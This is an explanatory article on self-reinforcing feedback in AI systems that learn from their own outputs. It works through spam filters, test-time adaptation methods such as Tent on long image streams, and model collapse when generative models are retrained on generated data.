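# Self-reinforcing feedback in AI systems that keep updating on their own judgments

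## What is a system that learns from its own judgments?

A self-updating AI system keeps changing after its release, based at least partly on its own outputs. Updates may change its weights (the numbers in a neural network that are set during training), a store of past work, or the instructions it runs on. With most AI products, developers instead train a model, freeze it and release it, so a chatbot that answers a question on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still describes deployed language models as largely static.

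A frozen model makes more errors when conditions in use differ from those in training, for example when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. Correct answers to retrain on may be hard to find. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that new or specialized fields may offer neither labeled data nor a reliable outside checker. The model's own output is always available and often right, but a model that learns from it also learns from its own errors. Training on an early error can make the model repeat it, and the repeated answer is then used as further evidence that the error is correct.

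*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as learning during use if information from use changes something that the running system stores and uses again. This excludes the text that a chatbot holds in working memory while it composes an answer. It also excludes the case in which a company saves records from use and trains a later model on them. The second exclusion is too broad for the study of feedback, because an error can also return through a later model's training data, and a slow loop can build on it just as a fast one can.

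### The loop in four steps

1. The system outputs something, such as a label, a text, a forecast or an action.
2. A log or a data set records the output, or the effect that the output had.
3. A training procedure turns the record into a learning signal, which marks some behavior as worth repeating.
4. The procedure updates the system, and the next output comes from the changed version.

Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary machine learning. Step 2 differs because the system's own work replaces ground truth. Ground truth is information about the correct answer that comes from outside the updating system, such as a label from a person who looked at the example.

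Some systems have a gate in step 4. In the agents that Chen and colleagues survey, one mechanism proposes changes and another selects among them or rejects them all. Image classifiers often have no such gate. The method introduced in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) changes the model immediately after each batch of images, and the changed model classifies the next batch.

### A mail filter that trains on its own labels

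Suppose a spam filter counts words in old mail that its owner sorted by hand. Ten of the sorted messages contain the word "invoice", five of them spam and five real bills, so the word isn't evidence either way. Then a real bill containing "invoice" arrives with a subject line in capitals, and the filter marks it as spam because of the capitals. The filter stores that label as training data, which brings the count for "invoice" to six spam and five legitimate, or about 55 percent spam.

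Suppose that ten more messages with the word arrive every week, eight of them real bills, and that the filter sends them to the spam folder whenever the percentage is above 50. In the first week it sends all ten there and labels each one "spam", so the count becomes 16 to 5, or 76 percent. The count is 26 to 5 (84 percent) after the second week and 36 to 5 (88 percent) after the third. The filter has become far more confident, although no one has checked a message since the hand-sorting. It produced 31 of the 36 spam labels itself, and 25 of those 31 are wrong.

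If the eleventh message had gone to the inbox, the same rule would instead have lowered the percentage from 45 to 12 in three weeks. That filter would make fewer errors, but its confidence would be just as high, so the owner could not tell from confidence alone which of the two filters was running.

The earlier the owner corrects the error, the less hand-labeling it takes. If the owner labels the first week's ten messages by hand, the count becomes 8 to 13 and the percentage drops to 38, which corrects the error. After three weeks of self-labeling, it takes six weeks of hand-labeled mail to bring the figure below 50, unless the owner also relabels the old messages. The owner may never notice the error. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) observes that users who never check the mail marked as spam supply no labels for it.

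The manual page for *sa-learn*, the training tool of the widely used open-source spam filter SpamAssassin, describes this loop as chaining the learned classifier's results back into training "so it reinforces its own decisions". According to the manual, this is safe only if someone retrains the classifier on its errors, and SpamAssassin does not support such chaining. By default, SpamAssassin learns automatically only from messages with extreme scores, below 0.1 or above 12.0, and it leaves the learned classifier's own rules out of that score. Stalwart's *Learning* describes a mail server whose filter learns using facts such as whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. Hand-checked labels, fixed rules and address books all serve as anchors, which tie the updating part of the system to a reference outside the loop.

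### Drift, and change that the system causes

Mail also changes by itself, as spammers drop one phrase and take up another, so a filter trained on last year's spam misses more and more of this year's. Researchers call such change drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) sorts drift by cause. A hospital's data can change because the population is ageing, which happens whether or not the hospital uses a model, or because a triage model alters which patients arrive.

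The two kinds of drift often occur together, because developers turn on updating to follow outside drift. To help separate them, developers can run the unadapted model, a frozen copy from before any updates made during use, on the same inputs. If both models get worse at the same pace, outside drift is probably the cause, but if only the updating model gets worse, the updates are responsible.

The test can miss this kind of feedback because a frozen model's predictions can still change what people do. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates them as risky, and the higher rate then helps cause a default. A frozen credit model would have the same effect. To measure this effect, the bank needs comparable applicants whose loan terms did not depend on the prediction.

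### Three ways to make a signal without a correct answer

A **pseudo-label** is a model's own prediction used as if it were the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The pseudo-label is "cat", and training treats it as certain. If predictions at 0.7 are right seven times in ten, three in ten of these labels are wrong, and training pushes the model toward them as strongly as toward the right ones. This reinforcement of the model's own mistakes is usually called confirmation bias.

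**Entropy** measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, using the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p. A prediction of 0.5/0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. A prediction of 0.9/0.1 has about 0.47 bits, and a completely certain prediction has 0. Wang and colleagues update their classifier to lower the entropy of its predictions, which requires no labels. But entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct. A picture of a dog that the model rates 0.9 "cat" has the same low entropy as one that it rates 0.9 "dog". Niu and colleagues say the method assumes that confident predictions are usually correct.

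Language models more often learn from a **reward**, a number that scores an output. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the same question many times. Each answer that matches the most frequent one gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. Suppose the model answers a sum ten times, giving "12" six times, "15" three times and "20" once. If the correct answer is 15, the three correct answers get 0, and training makes "12" more likely in the next round.

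### The four loops

In classifiers like the one in *Tent*, the feedback loop runs within a single stream of images. In generative models, which produce text or images, it runs through the training data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, study models trained on data generated by earlier models. For predictors, the loop runs through the outside world. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence the outcome being predicted. Language models can train on their own answers, as in *TTRL*, and agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) can also change without new weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examine agents that accumulate memories and write tools for their own later use.

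| Loop | What is updated | Where the signal comes from | How often ground truth enters | How fast the loop turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers that adapt during use | Often a small part of the weights; in *Tent*, under 1 percent | The model's own predictions on new images | Never, in the basic setting | Once per batch of images |
| Generative models retrained on generated data | The weights of each new model | Text or images from earlier models | Once per generation, if developers keep or add human data; otherwise never | Once per model generation |
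| Predictors that change their own outcomes | The predictor, refitted to new data | Outcomes that the predictions helped to produce | Every round, but mixed with the effect of the predictions | Once per retraining, after the outcomes are in |
| Language models and agents that learn from their own answers | Weights, or memory, tools and workflows | Votes among answers, the model's confidence or grades, records of past tasks | Never with votes alone; for agents, whenever a test, tool or user reports a real result | Once per training step, or after a task |

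The loops differ more in the ground-truth column than in the technology they use. A video site that retrains on clicks receives real events every day, but each click depends partly on where the site placed the video. For generative models, developers can choose how much human data to keep in training. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) contrasts discarding all earlier human data with keeping a fraction of it alongside the generated data.

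### Loops that shrink an error and loops that enlarge it

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a site that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video earns 5 minutes of watching on its own merits, plus half of whatever the site predicted. If the site predicts 10 minutes, visitors watch for 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes, and retraining gives 10 again. Ten is a **fixed point**, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. If the site starts with a prediction of 14, the next rounds give 12, 11 and 10.5, so the distance from the fixed point halves each time. A fixed point is stable when small departures from it shrink toward zero, as they do here.

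Now suppose the formula multiplies the prediction by 1.5 instead of 0.5. Two copies of the site that start at 10 and 14 minutes move to 20 and 26, then to 35 and 44, then to 57.5 and 71. The gap between them grows from 4 minutes to 6, then 9, then 13.5. Only something outside the formula, such as the length of the video, will stop the growth.

A disturbance shrinks if the factor that multiplies it in each round is smaller than one in size, and grows if the factor is larger. The factor can also be negative. Hardt mentions traffic predictions, which can defeat themselves when drivers jam the recommended route. With a factor of −0.5, an error of +4 becomes −2 and then +1, so the error changes sign each round as it shrinks. Feedback is not in itself a defect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that, in dynamical systems theory, a system may behave better with a feedback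 loop than without one. A thermostat is a familiar example.

A stable loop can still settle on a wrong value. In the example, half of the 10 minutes comes from the site's own prediction. A starker case is an update that only lowers the entropy of one two-class prediction. Here 0.5/0.5 is an unstable fixed point, because 0.51/0.49 moves toward complete certainty in the first class and 0.49/0.51 moves toward complete certainty in the second. Both of these outcomes are stable, and at most one is correct. Wang and colleagues note that a single prediction has this trivial solution, so they adjust shared parameters over a whole batch.

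### What a useful answer would look like

The basic comparison is between each updating system and the same model without adaptation. A second comparison is between the four loops, with classifiers as the reference case because they are the easiest to observe. A classifier loop can run thousands of times in one experiment, and the experimenter can withhold the correct labels from the model and use them to score it.

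Such a loop can fail in ways that call for different remedies. In prediction collapse, the system comes to give only a few classes or answers, whatever the input. (Model collapse is a different problem, in which generative models lose variety and accuracy over generations of training on generated data.) In a stable error, the system still responds to its input and looks settled, but it is wrong, like the mail filter in its third week.

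Self-updating sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, so an operator needs a quantity to measure and the level at which the outcome changes, such as how many wrong pseudo-labels a classifier can tolerate or how much human data a generative model needs in each generation. It also matters whether the operator can measure that quantity without ground truth, which these systems lack. The classifier results apply to a language model or an agent only if the same quantity also predicts the loop's outcome there.

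## Why do image classifiers that keep adapting get worse?

Tent, the entropy-lowering method from 2020, is the usual starting point for image classifiers that adapt during use. Many later methods are variations on it or attempts to fix it, and a single Tent update is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One update of Tent

A neural network turns an image into many channels of numbers. At several points, a normalization layer rescales each channel by subtracting a mean μ, dividing by a standard deviation σ, multiplying by a learned scale γ and adding a learned shift β.

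x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Normally, μ and σ are constants kept from training, but Wang and colleagues discard them. They update the model on each incoming batch of images (64 images in their largest experiments) as follows.

1. The network processes the batch, and each normalization layer computes μ and σ afresh from those 64 images. If a dirty lens has dulled all of them in the same way, this step can remove part of the effect.
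2. The network outputs its class probabilities, which count as its answers for the batch.
3. Tent averages the entropy of the 64 predictions and works out how a small change in each γ and β would alter that average.
4. A gradient step moves every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average. All other weights stay as they were.

Tent recomputes μ and σ for each batch, so only its updates to γ and β carry over to the next. Whatever it learns from its own predictions therefore accumulates in γ and β.

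Wang and colleagues first tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Recomputing only μ and σ gave an error of 49.9 percent, and the full method gave 44.0 percent. They restarted from the original weights for each kind and strength, so no run exceeded about 780 updates.

Confident predictions are more often right on average, but the correlation is weak. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar test with small pictures in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in the loss measured against the true labels.

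### Why a wrong guess gets stronger too

A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, gives each picture a score z, which is positive when it favors "cat". The probability of "cat" is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the prediction's entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so a gradient step that lowers the entropy changes z in proportion to z·p(1 − p). This quantity has the same sign as z, so a prediction that leans toward "cat" moves further that way, whichever animal the picture shows.

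The push also varies with the confidence p. It is zero at p = 0.5, is largest near p = 0.82, and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. A wrong prediction at 0.82 therefore produces a push more than twice as strong as a correct one at 0.6.

The pictures in a batch share γ and β, so each one's push affects the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch holds two cats and two dogs. The classifier gives both cats a probability of 0.8 for "cat". It gives one dog 0.6, wrongly labeling it a cat, and the other 0.4, correctly labeling it a dog. All four scores share a shift, and the pictures push it by +0.22, +0.22, +0.10 and −0.10. The two dogs' pushes cancel out, so with a step size of 1 the cats' pushes raise the shift by 0.44. This moves the second dog's probability from 0.40 to 0.51, and the classifier now labels it a cat too. From then on, all four pictures push the shift in the same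 direction.

A real network has thousands of scales and shifts, and many changes to them make correct guesses in every class more confident, which is why Tent usually helps at first. But answering "cat" with full certainty for every picture also brings the entropy to zero, so Tent's objective doesn't rule that out.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, reproduced both outcomes in a model small enough to plot, with one normalization layer and a linear classifier separating two clouds of points. They rotated the data slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. When the variance of that noise was 4, Tent found a good solution and stayed there. At 25, accuracy rose at first, but further updates moved the model past the good solution and toward the direction of the noise. Points spread widely along that direction, so a boundary across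 it is far from most of them, and a linear classifier is most confident about points far from its boundary. The model ended with low entropy and low accuracy.

### A stream of 7.5 million images

Researchers had usually tested classifiers on a single stream of 750,000 images, made by joining the 15 kinds of ImageNet-C corruption at full strength. Press and colleagues built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a stream ten times as long. Each image in CCC has two kinds of corruption, and as the stream progresses, one weakens while the other strengthens.

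They also held the difficulty steady. For each combination of damage, they measured what share of 5,000 images an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, still classified correctly. They then chose sequences of combinations that kept this share near 34 percent (Easy), 17 percent (Medium) or 2 percent (Hard). Each level has nine runs, one for each pairing of three speeds of change with three orders of damage. At 64 images per batch, one run involves about 117,000 updates.

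In this work, a model has "collapsed" once its accuracy drops below that of the unadapted model. The term covers more than prediction collapse, because a model can become less accurate than the unadapted one while still predicting all of its classes. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent, averaged over whole runs, including any early period when updating helped.

| Method | Shorter stream (750,000 images) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
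|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Fresh μ and σ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.51 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

The second and third rows come close to a controlled experiment, because Tent recomputes μ and σ as in the second row and adds only the gradient step. Recomputing alone, which stores nothing between batches, raises accuracy at every level. Adding the gradient step lowers accuracy on CCC-Easy from 42.6 to 3.9 percent. The damage to the images is the same in both rows, so drift from outside can't explain the gap.

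ETA is a more careful version of Tent. It learns only from predictions with low entropy, and it skips those that resemble what it has already seen. It has the best accuracy in the table on the shorter stream, which has 750,000 images, but it averages only 1.1 percent on CCC-Medium. The two streams are about equally hard for the unadapted model, which scores 18.0 percent on the shorter one and 17.3 percent on CCC-Medium. CCC also changes gradually and mixes types of damage, but its length is the most likely reason ETA does so much worse on it.

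ETA's accuracy on CCC-Hard is close to the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran ETA on this level and counted its predictions for ten randomly chosen classes. The predictions were varied at first, but the variety shrank abruptly. The run ended in prediction collapse in the strict sense, with ETA assigning no image to any of the ten classes even though the stream contained all classes equally often.

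EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. With this penalty, ResNet-50 stays more accurate than the unadapted model at all three levels. But when Press and colleagues ran EATA on a vision transformer, an image classifier with the type of architecture that language models use, it did worse than the unadapted transformer. It scored 38.5 percent against 42.0 percent on CCC-Medium, and 8.6 percent against 22.0 percent on CCC-Hard. This failure again didn't show up on the shorter stream, where EATA scored 44.4 percent and the unadapted transformer 40.1 percent.

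The transformer's score on CCC-Medium fell to 16.5 percent when the researchers doubled the penalty, even though a stronger penalty should hold the weights closer to a model that works.

### A benchmark on which nothing seems to go wrong

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found a more reassuring result in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 kinds of damage to small images from ten classes. When Tent started afresh for each of the 75 combinations of kind and strength, it beat the unadapted model by an average of 13.3 percentage points. It did worse in six combinations, mostly light changes to brightness or contrast, where the unadapted model was already at least 90 percent accurate.

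They then ran Tent through 256 batches without restoring the weights, cycling through six kinds of damage at full strength. Gaussian noise came up twice, with 160 other batches in between, and accuracy on it rose from 74.4 percent the first time to 76.4 percent the second. They found no sign of decline in Tent or in the two other methods they tested.

This conflicts with the CCC results less than it seems to, because a CCC run has about 460 times as many updates and the CIFAR task is much easier. The unadapted model gets 56 percent of the fully damaged CIFAR pictures right, and fresh values of μ and σ raise that to about 80 percent. Most of the guesses that Tent reinforces on CIFAR are therefore correct, compared with fewer than three in ten at the same stage on CCC-Medium.

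Guha Majumdar and Saha used a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each step, in their CIFAR run than Press and colleagues used for Tent (0.001 versus 0.00025). The rates aren't directly comparable, because the CIFAR run used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, while Press and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent. Still, there is no reason to think that the CIFAR run took smaller steps. Its short length and easier task are better explanations for its stability. Guha Majumdar and Saha say they did not test longer streams.

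Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran Tent for longer in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. Their unadapted model had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as the one in the earlier study (56.5 percent), and they also used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Tent averaged 77.8 percent accuracy over one pass through the 15 kinds of damage, or about 2,300 updates with 64 images per batch. When they repeated the sequence 20 times without a restart, average accuracy over the whole run was 20.1 percent. The earlier study's 256 batches would cover only about a ninth of the first pass, when Tent still appears to work well.

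But a long stream doesn't always make Tent collapse. Press and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, over 30 times as many as in the repeated sequence, and saw no collapse. They don't give the learning rate for that run, so it isn't clear why the two results differ.

### An averaged teacher postpones the decline

A common repair uses two copies of the model. The student learns by gradient steps, and the teacher supplies the pseudo-labels that the student learns from. After each update, the teacher moves a small way toward the student:

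new teacher = β · old teacher + (1 − β) · student

Here β is an averaging factor, usually 0.999, and is unrelated to the shift in the normalization layers. Averaging smooths out the student's erratic steps, so the teacher's labels should be more reliable. CoTTA works this way and also resets a random 0.1 percent of the weights to their original values at every update.

Sójka and colleagues show why averaging alone can't work for long. After n updates, the original weights' share of the teacher is βⁿ. If β is 0.999, that share is 37 percent after 1,000 updates and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000. The rest is an average of past students, including any errors they had learned. The teacher's labels then get worse, the student learns from them, and the next average includes that student.

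To isolate the effect, the researchers removed all other safeguards and kept only the teacher, the student and one learning objective. They tested the consistency objective from CoTTA, which trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. Over one pass of ImageNet-C, accuracy was 27.3 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for the unadapted model. Over 20 passes, it was 7.9 percent, compared with 18.0 percent, and on CCC-Medium it was 1.6 percent, compared with 16.8 percent. The decline began after two or three passes. A slower teacher, with β at 0.9999, did better over 20 passes than a teacher with frozen weights, but did much worse than the frozen teacher when the researchers extended the run to 100 passes.

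Complete methods, which have extra safeguards, did somewhat better. Sójka and colleagues tested four such methods that rely on averaged teachers, using five long benchmarks and two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, accuracy ended at least 1 percent below that of the unadapted model. On CCC-Medium with 64 images per batch, all four methods fell below the unadapted model.

Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, CoTTA averaged 52.8 percent accuracy, the highest of any method tested and almost three times that of the unadapted model. But with each pass, CoTTA got more of the images wrong that the unadapted model had classified correctly. Overall accuracy can hide these losses for a long time if new correct answers outnumber them. Sójka and colleagues suspect that CoTTA's accuracy would eventually fall on this benchmark too if the run were long enough.

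### Newer methods on the same streams

Lim and colleagues ran the most recent broad comparison on CCC. They tested ten methods in their plain form with ResNet-50, and seven scored below the unadapted model on at least one difficulty level. PALM, from 2025, scored below it on all three, with 1.6 percent on CCC-Easy.

The three that stayed above it were SAR, ROID and PeTTA, the method introduced in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023). All three use the original weights to limit how far the model moves: SAR restores them when its predictions become extremely confident, ROID keeps blending them in, and PeTTA pulls the model back toward them more strongly as it moves away. This isn't sufficient, though, since EATA and CoTTA also do it and were among the seven.

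Adding a newer component can also make a stable older method unstable. ROID alone reached 49.9 percent accuracy on CCC-Easy, but with COME, a 2025 alternative to plain entropy minimization, it scored 0.12 percent, about the rate of random guessing.

For a vision transformer, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
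| ETA (2022) | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
| CMF (2024) | 61.5 | 51.5 | 1.8 |
| C-MAE (2024) | 51.2 | 43.5 | 26.9 |
| ROID (2024) | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| REM (2025) | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |

Every method in the table performs worse than no adaptation on at least one level. On CCC-Hard, ROID and REM fall short by less than the spread between their runs (8 to 10 points), so some runs probably kept working while others failed badly. In the same comparison, ETA and ROID outperformed the unadapted transformer on all levels once the researchers also reset the models to their original weights.

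The exact scores need some caution, because the same method can beat the unadapted model in one run and lose to it in another. On CCC-Hard, EATA with ResNet-50 beat the unadapted model in the run by Press and colleagues (8.7 percent) but lost to it in the run by Lim and colleagues (0.82 percent). ETA showed the reverse on CCC-Medium, losing in the first run (1.1 percent) and winning in the second (19.0 percent). PeTTA beat the unadapted model on CCC-Medium in the runs by Lim and colleagues (22.6 against 16.9 percent) and lost to it in the run by Sójka and colleagues (13.4 against 16.8 percent).

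Details of the setup may explain some of this. When Press and colleagues weakened EATA's penalty to the value that had worked best on a shorter tuning stream, its score on CCC-Hard dropped from 8.7 to 3.8 percent. It is therefore hard to predict from the method alone whether a particular system will keep working.

### What makes decline likely

Errors have more time to build up over a longer stream of images, but how fast they build up depends on the images and the settings. Hard shifts matter because they lower the share of correct guesses at the start. Wang and colleagues reported an example in their first paper, without using a long stream. A network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits had an error of 18.2 percent, which Tent cut to 10.0 percent. In the opposite direction, the error was 71.3 percent without adaptation, and Tent raised it to 79.8 percent.

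The mix of classes within a batch also matters. A camera above a motorway may see only cars for an hour. In the two-class example above, a batch of only cats would push the shared shift toward "cat" with no dogs to oppose it. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a method with an averaged teacher, through CIFAR-10-C 20 times with a few classes dominating each batch. It did better than the unadapted model in the first few passes but later fell below it. Sójka and colleagues also ran RoTTA for 20 passes, but with the classes evenly mixed, and its accuracy averaged 82.3 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the unadapted model. The two setups may differ in other ways, but in a simplified mathematical model by Hoang and colleagues, the class mix and the update rate are both among the causes of collapse.

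The effect isn't universal. Lim and colleagues skewed the class mix over time in the 750,000-image, 1,000-class stream, and ETA scored 43.6 percent with or without the skew.

Small batches are a related risk because they give poorer estimates of μ and σ and lead to more updates for the same number of images. When Sójka and colleagues cut the batch from 64 images to 10 and lowered the learning rate to match, CoTTA's average accuracy over their five long benchmarks fell from 42.7 to 16.9 percent, while RoTTA's hardly changed.

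With a high learning rate, one bad batch can move the model far before later batches can correct it. At ten times its default learning rate, CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream fell from 56.0 to 10.3 percent, where random guessing gives 10. The same change slightly raised the accuracy of AdaContrast, which also uses an averaged teacher, from 81.8 to 83.6 percent. An operator without labels has little basis for choosing the rate, and a rate tuned on other data may not work. Sójka and colleagues found that the learning rate that gave CoTTA its best accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C, 52.8 percent, gave 11.2 percent on repeated CIFAR-10-C.

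## What happens when generative models are retrained on their own output?

Tent pushes a classifier toward whichever class it already favors, but a generative model can lose variety without any such push. When a new model trains on a limited sample of the previous model's text or images, some rare cases are missing by chance. The new model can't produce cases that were missing from its training data, so the next sample has even less variety, and over the generations these losses add up to model collapse.

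### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. It writes 1,000 sentences, and a second model learns the frequency from those. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the second model gives the disease a probability of zero and never writes about it, so no later model can learn about it from the generated text.

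By chance, two of the 1,000 sentences may instead mention the disease, and the second model then writes about it twice as often as it should. Averaged over many runs, the share stays at one in 1,000. But a share that rises can later fall to zero, and it then stays there. The disease has vanished from 53 percent of runs after two generations, 73 percent after five and 84 percent after ten.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how a model repeatedly retrained on its own output, with no real data added, eventually puts all the probability on one outcome. Chance alone determines which outcome survives, and each outcome's probability of surviving equals its initial share. An outcome that starts at 51 percent therefore takes over in 51 percent of runs and vanishes in the other 49 percent. By contrast, updates that lower the entropy of a two-class prediction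 favor the more probable class, so 51 percent grows to certainty every time.

Xie and Hu list two sources of error in real training besides sampling: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit. The settings developers use to generate text can also favor common output. A low "temperature", for example, makes likely words even likelier, so rare ones drop out of the next training set sooner.

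### The Gaussian case

The bell curve, or Gaussian, is simple enough for an exact calculation. It has a mean μ and a variance σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that each generation draws n values from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean m and variance s² that make those values most probable:

m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

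The expected average squared distance of the values from the old mean μ is σ². But s² uses the distance from m, which lies in the middle of the sample and so is closer to the values than μ is. The difference is exactly (m − μ)², and its expected value is σ²/n. Therefore

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = σ² · (n − 1)/n.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) give (n − 1)/n as the expected fraction of the original variance that remains after a curve is first fitted to n real values. If each later generation is fitted only to n values drawn from the previous curve, the same factor applies each time, so the expected variance after t generations is ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ of the original. With n = 100, about 37 percent remains after 100 generations and under 1 percent after 500. With n = 10,000, 99 percent remains after 100 generations.

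These figures are averages over many runs, and a few runs with unusually large variance pull them up. With n = 100, the median run keeps only about 13 percent of its original variance after 100 generations. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, keeps the average at 100 percent, but the median still falls to about 36 percent because random gains and losses multiply. For example, a 10 percent gain followed by a 10 percent loss leaves 99 percent of the starting variance.

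Meanwhile, the fitted mean drifts from the true mean. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared distance between them rises toward σ², and the curve ends up as a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean. With the n − 1 correction, the expected squared distance grows by σ²/n per generation without limit.

### Experiments with text and images

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported the best-known language-model experiments in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations.

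Each generation was scored by its perplexity on real text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text scored about 20 to 28 points worse. When a random 10 percent of the original text stayed in each generation's training data, the decline was minor.

In this experiment, the method of generating text was a cause alongside sampling loss. The researchers used beam search, which favors common phrases because it looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random.

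Variance may also be the wrong thing to track. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that variance usually takes a very large number of generations to become negligible, while the quality and diversity of generated images fall quickly. The paper studies diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. The first model trained on 32,768 real CIFAR-10 images, and each later model trained from scratch on images generated by the one before. The early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy images from their training sets. When the experiment started with 1,024 real images, even the first model copied.

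The generated images had bunched into many tight clusters, although together the clusters covered about the same range as before. Shi and colleagues estimated the entropy of each training set, which here measures how widely its images were spread. This entropy correlated strongly (0.91) with the logarithm of the distance from the new images to their nearest training images. Part of that correlation is expected, because both measures depend on distances between neighboring images.

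### Starting again from the base model

A developer who retrains on generated text can start each generation from the original model or from the previous generation's weights. Errors can pass from one generation to the next through the data in either case, and also through the weights if training starts from the previous generation's.

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the two options over 50 generations, again with OPT-125m. They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from software documentation. In each generation, the latest model continued every passage, and the next model trained for five passes on those continuations alone.

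To measure variety, they had every generation answer the same prompts and converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated, on a logarithmic scale, the volume the answers filled in those 384 dimensions. By generation 50, this figure had fallen by 151 in the run that restarted from the base model and by 1,537 in the run that carried its weights forward. If the fall is spread evenly over the dimensions, each keeps about 67 percent of its original variance in the first run and about 2 percent in the second.

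The size of the gap between the two runs depends heavily on which generation is compared. The runs were similar for the first six generations, with falls of 135 and 156 at generation 6. The restarted run then stayed between about −108 and −181, with no clear further decline. The other run swung widely, from −1,223 at generation 20 to −305 at generation 35 and −2,192 at generation 42.

Restarting did not preserve variety in wording. The share of word pairs that were distinct fell from 73 to 33 percent in the restarted run and from 72 to 25 percent in the run with carried-forward weights. Repetition of longer phrases increased in both runs, but it ended about seven times as high with carried-forward weights.

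Some of the damage to the carried-forward model may also come from training for so long on a narrow set of texts, regardless of who or what wrote them. After 50 generations, that model had made 250 passes over its training data, while each restarted model had made five. A third run that trained just as long on the original human passages would separate the effect of prolonged training from the effect of training on model output.

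### Keeping the old data

In all these experiments except Shumailov and colleagues' 10 percent variant, generated data completely replaced the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that human text doesn't vanish from the internet when generated text appears, so they tested adding each generation's output to the earlier data. They found that replacing data led toward collapse while accumulating data avoided it, in language models and in generators of images and molecules.

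The Gaussian example shows why. Suppose the first batch holds n real values, and each generation adds n values from the current model and refits the curve to everything collected so far. The second batch makes up half the data when it is added, the third a third, and so on. The random error in batch i therefore moves the mean only 1/i as far as it would on its own, and adds only 1/i² as much to the expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected squared error never rises more than about 64 percent above its level after the first batch, no matter how many generations follow. If each batch instead replaces the last, every new error moves the mean by its full amount.

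Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same sum for linear regression. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar limit for Gaussians in several dimensions. In their example, which starts with 20 real values and adds 10 generated ones per round, the mean's expected squared error rises by 74 percent in total and then levels off.

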